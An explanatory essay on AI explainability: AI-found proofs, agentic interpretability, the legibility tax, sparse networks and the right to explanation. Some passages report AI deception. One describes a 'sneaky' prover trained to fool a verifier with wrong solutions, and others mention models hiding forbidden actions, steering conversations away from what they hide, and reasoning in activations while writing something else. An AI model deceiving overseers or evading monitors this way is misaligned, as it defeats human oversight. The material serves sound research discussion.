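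That first step is the one the readable accounts leave out. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, shows how the hypothesis follows from the upper limit, but traces the limit itself back to 13 further assumptions that it doesn't prove. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) gives a much shorter derivation and states openly that it doesn't derive the crucial bound. Twelve days after Alpöge's announcement, people could explain how the proof was organised and where the hard part was, but they still relied on the computer for that part.

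This is probably the best example so far of an accurate explanation that no human fully understands, but it doesn't show that no human ever could. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whose reaction Torres describes, expects that extracting the main ideas will take years.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shouldn't count as one, because a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. They are right that insight is missing, but it seems better to call this a proof that people don't understand yet. The hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can safely use it in their own work. De Toffoli and Duede also note that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, so defining proof by readability would sometimes mean favouring the less reliable argument.

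### Checked, understood, or both

Two other results from 2026 show that the difficulty doesn't come simply from AI having done the work. In early November a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns computers answering a yes-or-no question about a large set of data while reading as little of it as possible. The conjecture implies that on most random inputs a quantum computer can't answer with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one, as The Quantum Insider explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). The company's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson, who had posed the problem with Andris Ambainis, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that Lean has checked the proof and that human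 experts have worked through and understood it.

The other result is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had found by July with Fable's help. The conjecture is about sets of formulas that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another. Squaring, for instance, can't be reversed, because it turns both 3 and −3 into 9. According to the conjecture, if a set's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its formulas, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another set of the same kind can reverse it.

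A single set of formulas that meets the condition but can't be reversed is enough to disprove the conjecture. A reader can check such an example by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different lists of numbers give the same result. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

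Checking a result and understanding it are separate achievements, and either is possible without much of the other. A student can check every step of the counterexample and still have no idea why anyone would have thought of its formulas. For the Riemann hypothesis, a computer has checked every step, but no person has yet followed them all. Experts can both check the Aaronson–Ambainis proof and explain why it works.

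For the refused applicant, checking might often be enough. An auditor could confirm by a rerun that the missed payment caused the refusal, even if neither of them understood the network. But a rerun can't show her whether the bank was right to consider missed payments, just as the Lean checkers can't show a mathematician why the primes behave as they do.

Even a well-understood proof shows only why a theorem is true, not how Claude came up with the argument. Similarly, a chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing that checkmate follows in 12 moves, whether or not its own calculation took that route. A mathematician usually cares only about why the theorem is true. But someone who suspects that a model refused her because of her race wants to know how it reached that decision, which even a flawless justification won't show.

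### Models as tutors

The grandmasters had to learn from a fixed set of puzzles and couldn't ask AlphaZero questions. Been Kim, one of the researchers on that project, would like models to behave more like good tutors. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) describe how large language models (LLMs) could do this. In "agentic interpretability", a model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it through conversation, while working out what she knows and where she is confused.

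Been Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, and give her puzzles slightly too hard to solve alone. It could also invent a word, such as "super_chess_37", for an idea that has no name, so they could discuss it. Kim and colleagues connect this with research on adding new words to a model's vocabulary, such as a word for what the model counts as a good answer.

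New words are a partial answer to the compression argument, because an explanation can be very short once both parties share a concept. A doctor can say "appendicitis" to a colleague and be understood at once because both spent years learning what it involves. But someone has to teach the concept first. It is reasonable to ask a chess professional or a loan officer to learn new concepts, but it is a lot to ask of a person who wants to know why she can't have a loan.

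So far this is a proposal, illustrated with imaginary examples. It includes two suggested tests of whether it works. If the person has learned one of the model's concepts, she should be able to predict how the model will apply it to new cases, or do better at a task that depends on it, such as winning more chess games. If she instead wants to improve the model, she should be able to get it to do more of what she wants.

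Such tests are hard to run because what the person says affects what the model teaches her next, and no two conversations are alike. Been Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people for some of the early work. But Hong and Roth found that explanations helped language models predict GPT-4's answers far more than they helped human volunteers, so a method that teaches language models well might do little for people. Conversations are also hard for outsiders to examine and debate, so Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting.

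They acknowledge that models often can't identify the causes of their own behavior, which agrees with most of the experiments on introspection. A model with this limitation can still teach chess, because the moves show whether the lesson was sound. The limitation is a bigger obstacle when the model is teaching people about itself. They hope that the person and the model can then investigate together, with the person suggesting situations and the model showing what it would do in them.

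The researchers acknowledge that the proposal's main weakness is its dependence on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could steer the conversation away from what it was hiding. For high-stakes safety work, they therefore recommend methods that inspect a model's internals without its cooperation. In 2025 they wrote that most advanced models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to catch up. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was citing cases in which AI systems had tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the period may be shorter than the researchers hoped.

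A model that keeps track of what someone knows, as a good tutor does, can also identify which false explanation she is least likely to question. Yampolskiy warned in 2019 that advanced AI could fit its explanations to the mental limits of particular people to manipulate them.

Been Kim and colleagues suggest catching such a model with "open-model surgery". Researchers would question it while switching off or strengthening parts of its network, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with changes it didn't control. But inconsistent answers wouldn't prove deception, since a model can misdescribe its own workings without any intent to mislead, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did with its addition. The surgery also requires access to the model's activations, so an ordinary chatbot user couldn't perform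 it.

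## What explaining costs in capability

A requirement to explain decisions can be a small burden for one AI system and make another impractical to use. Suppose our bank uses a language model to judge applications, and a regulator orders it to explain every refusal. If the bank goes back to its old formula, it may make worse decisions, because the formula misses things the language model picks up. If it keeps the language model and reruns each refused application with altered details, its decisions stay as good as before, but it pays for extra computing and applicants wait longer. If neither option satisfies the regulator, the bank may give up on AI, or never start using it. People whom the language model would rightly have approved then go without loans, and they probably never find out that it would have approved them.

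Requiring AI to explain itself can weaken the model, use extra computing, or keep a useful system from being built. These are separate problems, and a method that reduces one can increase another. Most of the argument so far has been about whether a model has to be weaker for people to understand it.

### Simple models that do as well

When DARPA announced its explainable AI programme, it published a chart in which the most accurate kinds of model were also the hardest to explain. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls the chart fictional in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), because it wasn't based on data and its axes had no units. She thinks it is a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She wants people to use inherently interpretable models for important decisions, ones whose workings a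 person can follow directly, like our bank's formula.

Her argument is mainly about tables whose columns record things people recognise, such as income or missed payments. She reports that on well-prepared tables of this kind, neural networks and other complex methods often do no better than simple formulas or short lists of rules.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that a computer extracted from past cases. The list predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

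- he is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences
- the person has more than three earlier offences

According to Rudin, the list is as accurate as COMPAS. It is also easier to use correctly because it has fewer entries to fill in. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

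A readable model can still be unfair. A 19-year-old man with a clean record can see at once why the list predicts his arrest, and he could reasonably object that he can't change his age or sex. He would find it much harder to raise that objection against COMPAS, because its owner keeps the formula secret.

Rudin also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using cable records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, different methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. But because the team could understand its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and in the end the most accurate models were simple.

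A loss of one percentage point in accuracy can matter, since a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year would make 1,000 more mistakes. The grid project suggests that engineers can sometimes recover such a loss by using what they learn from a readable model, though that takes time and skill. Much of Rudin's evidence comes from projects she worked on in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She accepts that some important decisions may require a black box, but had not come across such a decision when she wrote.

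Cynthia Rudin convincingly explains why black boxes remain popular even where they aren't more accurate. A company can charge for every COMPAS prediction, but it would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy. Switching to the rules would cost the company profit without making the courts' predictions less accurate.

For a bank that knows only three facts about each applicant, a simple formula is probably almost as accurate as a complex model. A language model is worth having when the bank also has text to read, such as a letter explaining that a payment was late because the applicant was in hospital. No existing list of three rules can read that letter. Rudin agrees that complex networks have a large advantage in tasks such as recognising images, although she thinks engineers can make parts of them interpretable without losing accuracy.

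### Training a model to show its working

In 2024 OpenAI measured how much accuracy a language model loses when its answers have to be readable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for right answers. It became very accurate, but its written solutions got longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. People had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those of a less heavily trained model.

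The researchers then rewarded solutions that were easy to check as well as correct:

1. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. They trained the large model, the prover, to write solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for right solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that the verifier found convincing.
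3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so that the same tricks would no longer fool it, and started again.

Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover and reject every wrong one, including those designed to fool it. The real verifier fell short of that, but people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they were about as good at it as they had been at judging the model's solutions before any of this training.

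*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of 60% for the readable model and 80% for the other model. The readable model's accuracy improved only half as much as the other's. Researchers call this loss the "legibility tax".

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax, because one text had to serve both for working out the answer and for presenting it. They suggested letting one model solve the problem however it liked and having a second model turn the result into a readable solution. Kim and Lee tried this with small open models:

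| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only to be right | 57.0% |
| The same model with a translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be right and readable | 22.3% |

The translator almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but it requires a second model to rewrite every solution, which takes more computing. Kim and Lee noticed that the translated solutions were shorter and better organised, but didn't test whether people found them easier to check. They also point out that the single model may have done so badly partly because it had no space to think before writing its solution.

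The translator makes the answer easier to justify but doesn't explain how the solver found it. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer, which is much weaker than the word's usual meaning. The solver could have guessed the answer and the translator could then have written a good proof of it, which would be enough for a pupil but not for our applicant.

The bank would also have trouble training such a system. Both experiments needed problems with known answers, and a bank never finds out which of the people it refused would have repaid.

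### Reasoning without words

OpenAI's result might suggest that models become harder to follow as they become more capable. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this on 12 models that anyone can download, using 84,396 chains of thought about maths, science and logic problems. They cut each chain off at various points and had a much weaker model try to finish the problem from there. If the weaker model often succeeded, the reasoning must have included the steps it needed.

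More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was only −0.39, where −1 would mean a perfect trade-off. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, with 81% of answers right, but ranked eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the next most accurate, with 70%, and ranked first for helpfulness. So at least among these 12, a capable model can write reasoning that a weaker one can use, though this doesn't show whether people could use it.

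Helpful reasoning was often long. Kimi K2 Thinking and two other models with helpful reasoning typically wrote about 3,800 to 4,800 fragments of text per problem, with a lot of repetition and changes of direction. Gemma 3 12B, which ranked seventh for helpfulness, wrote only 686. Companies that want cheap, fast answers have an incentive to shorten the reasoning and may remove steps that a reader needs.

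Letting models reason in their activations and write very little could save more. A model that chooses each fragment of text from 100,000 possibilities conveys at most about 17 bits per fragment. A list of 4,000 activations, each stored in 16 bits, can hold up to 64,000 bits. A model won't use all of that capacity, but the comparison shows how much a chain of thought can leave out. As Claude Mythos 5.2 shows, models are already getting better at reasoning without words.

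A rule that models must reason in writing would therefore reduce their capabilities more as they got better at reasoning without writing. The rule might also achieve little, because a model could still do the important reasoning in its activations and write down something else. Outsiders can't easily measure this trade-off in the leading commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because the companies provide only summaries of the reasoning.

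### Networks built to be read

OpenAI has also tried to build a network whose internal workings people can follow. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to many others, so it is hard to isolate the parts responsible for an output. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left.

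They then looked for the smallest part of a network, called a circuit, that could do a particular task. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this had only nine connections. One unit detects the opening mark and another registers which kind it is. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the mark and copies its kind from the second. The model could still do the task when the researchers disabled everything outside the circuit, but mostly couldn't when they disabled the circuit itself.

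Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model use one bracket where it needed two. When they tested this, the model made that mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Very few of the explanations that language models write about themselves would let anyone predict such a specific failure.

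The sparse networks' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. But the sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run. If that ratio held for larger models, a model that costs £1 million to train would cost £100 million to £1 billion in sparse form. An assessment that costs a penny would cost £1 to £10, so our bank might afford to run a sparse model, but it couldn't afford to train one.

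Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse networks will ever match the leading models. Larger networks gave them a better combination of ability and readability, but they found it difficult to keep the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Examining circuits by hand also takes time, about a day of a researcher's work for each of the three they studied. They mention that very capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

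An alternative that may sacrifice less capability is to train a sparse network as a companion to an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues built "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the companion's activations that recorded which quotation mark had opened the text, then translated the change back. This made the ordinary model much more likely to print the other mark. They suggest using such companions to study narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. A bank might want one that covers only loan decisions. So far, though, the results are preliminary and concern very simple tasks.

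Later work has done more to make such networks readable than to reduce their loss of capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, found that people can identify what a substantial share of the remaining individual weights in sparse networks mean, far more than in ordinary networks. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) instead builds the network from parts whose functions people can read. Some combine features in ways that resemble "and", "or" and "not", while others are named detectors. Models with either kind of part reportedly did as well as ordinary ones. However, one way of keeping the parts separate prevents them from sharing building blocks, which may make a model worse at handling unfamiliar combinations of ideas. The paper has not yet measured this effect.

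The largest claims come from Guide Labs, a company that markets interpretable AI. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024; updated by the company's head in March 2026) presents the company's model Steerling-8B as proof that "capability and understanding are not at odds". The model has 8 billion weights, many more than OpenAI's sparse networks. It divides each prediction into contributions from about 33,000 concepts the company taught it, about 100,000 it developed during training, and a remainder.

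The company says Steerling-8B performs "within range" of models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data. If so, it is far more practical than a sparse network. But "within range" could still mean worse, and a model with 8 billion weights is small compared with the leading commercial models. Its explanations are also incomplete. If the concept "unreliable borrower" contributed most to a refusal, our applicant would still want to know why the model applied it to her, and part of the decision might come from the remainder.

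### When nobody can list the criteria in advance

If explanations do reduce accuracy, people may not have a right to them. In 2026 the philosophers Cordasco and Véliz made this argument in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, against a right based on informed self-advocacy, as Vredenburgh's is. It runs as follows:

1. To help people stand up for their interests, an explanation must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently.
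2. In some decisions, people have to discover the right criteria as they go along and can't lay them down in advance.
3. In such decisions, making explanations reliable and verifiable conflicts with making accurate decisions. This applies to people, and AI systems have a similar problem.
4. Requiring detailed explanations would therefore make these decisions systematically worse.
5. So the interest in self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to explanation.

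For example, if an editor choosing first novels had to give every rejected author reasons that anyone could check, she might start judging books by length, genre and the author's qualifications. Her explanations would be true and verifiable, but she would miss original books. A model trained on decades of successful novels might get worse in the same way if it could use only criteria its owner could state.

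The argument is less persuasive for loans. The bank knows in advance that it wants to predict repayment, even if it has to discover what predicts it. Rudin's examples are of this kind, and in them simple models lost little or no accuracy. The argument is also hard to test in the cases where it seems strongest. To show that the editor's unexplained choices are more accurate, somebody would have to know how the rejected novels would have done, and most of them are never published.

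The quality of decisions also depends on how many mistakes people can correct afterwards. Suppose a bank's opaque model wrongly refuses 50 fewer people a year than an explainable one, but either model refuses another 100 because of errors in their files. If explanations let 80 of those 100 people correct their files, the explainable model leaves 30 fewer people wrongly refused, even though its initial decisions were less accurate.

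Cordasco and Véliz think an organisation can owe someone a detailed explanation for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. An office that stops someone's benefits might therefore owe that person as much explanation on their view as on Vredenburgh's, though for different reasons. Vredenburgh's argument allows for some loss of accuracy, since it requires only that the burden of explanations be tolerable.

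*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that organisations should avoid AI systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the output. An opaque system can still support an important decision in another role if someone can explain the decision itself. At our bank, for example, a language model could search files for entries that seem to belong to somebody else, and a loan officer could then decide by the published formula. The officer wouldn't need to know how the model found a suspicious entry, because she could check the entry herself.

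This arrangement is sensible when people can check what the AI finds. It may still be less accurate, because an AI that is much better than the officer might make fewer mistakes deciding alone, as AI systems did in many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined.

### What a requirement would keep out of use

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make neural networks practical, told *Wired* in 2018 that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. He argued that people can't explain most of what they do either, and have to make up a story when asked. He thought regulators should judge AI by its performance, for instance by running experiments to see whether it is biased.

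He was right about the stories, as Claude's account of its addition showed. But the weaker requirements that already exist haven't been a disaster. American lenders had been required to give reasons for refusals for about four decades when he spoke, and they still managed to use automated scoring. Europe's data protection law came into force the same year, and AI has advanced enormously since then. But neither law requires a full account of a network, so their record is weak evidence of what would happen if one did.

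Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that opacity also keeps organisations from using AI in some financial and safety-critical work, because nobody can be sure of the limits of its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. He adds that the law requires mortgage lending decisions to be explainable, which rules out opaque models.

A law requiring explanations may keep a good model out of mortgage lending, and borrowers may be worse off as a result. A power company, however, may refuse to let a model control its grid because nobody knows when it will fail. In that case, abolishing the legal requirement wouldn't help, but understanding the model might. Interpretability research could therefore make AI more useful as well as easier to explain. Amodei expects this research to give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations.

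He nevertheless opposes legally requiring companies to examine their models' internals, at least for now, because the methods are so new that it isn't clear what a law should ask for. He would rather require companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. Anthropic would have to comply with any such law, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the current limits of the tools support his view. He set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027, and Anthropic's own interpretability team still doubts how reliable its tools are. His objection is weaker against requiring a bank to rerun a loan application with a missed payment removed, since the bank can do that without looking inside the model.

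Some people who fear that AI could escape human control see the cost of explanation as a possible advantage. A law could require developers to show by experiment which changes to a model's input or internal state would change its answer. These experiments would be fairly cheap for a model that uses concepts people recognise, because testers would know what to vary, but much more expensive for a model that uses concepts no human has. The law would therefore discourage companies from building the systems that are hardest to understand, and perhaps hardest to control, without stopping AI development as a whole.

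Even people sympathetic to this idea worry that a broad law could come close to a ban, that a narrow one would have loopholes, and that companies and regulators would argue endlessly about what counts as an adequate explanation. The systems that lost capability also wouldn't necessarily be the most dangerous ones. A program that predicts protein shapes may rely on patterns that no biologist has a name for and still be harmless, while a chatbot could use concepts everyone understands to talk lonely customers out of their savings.
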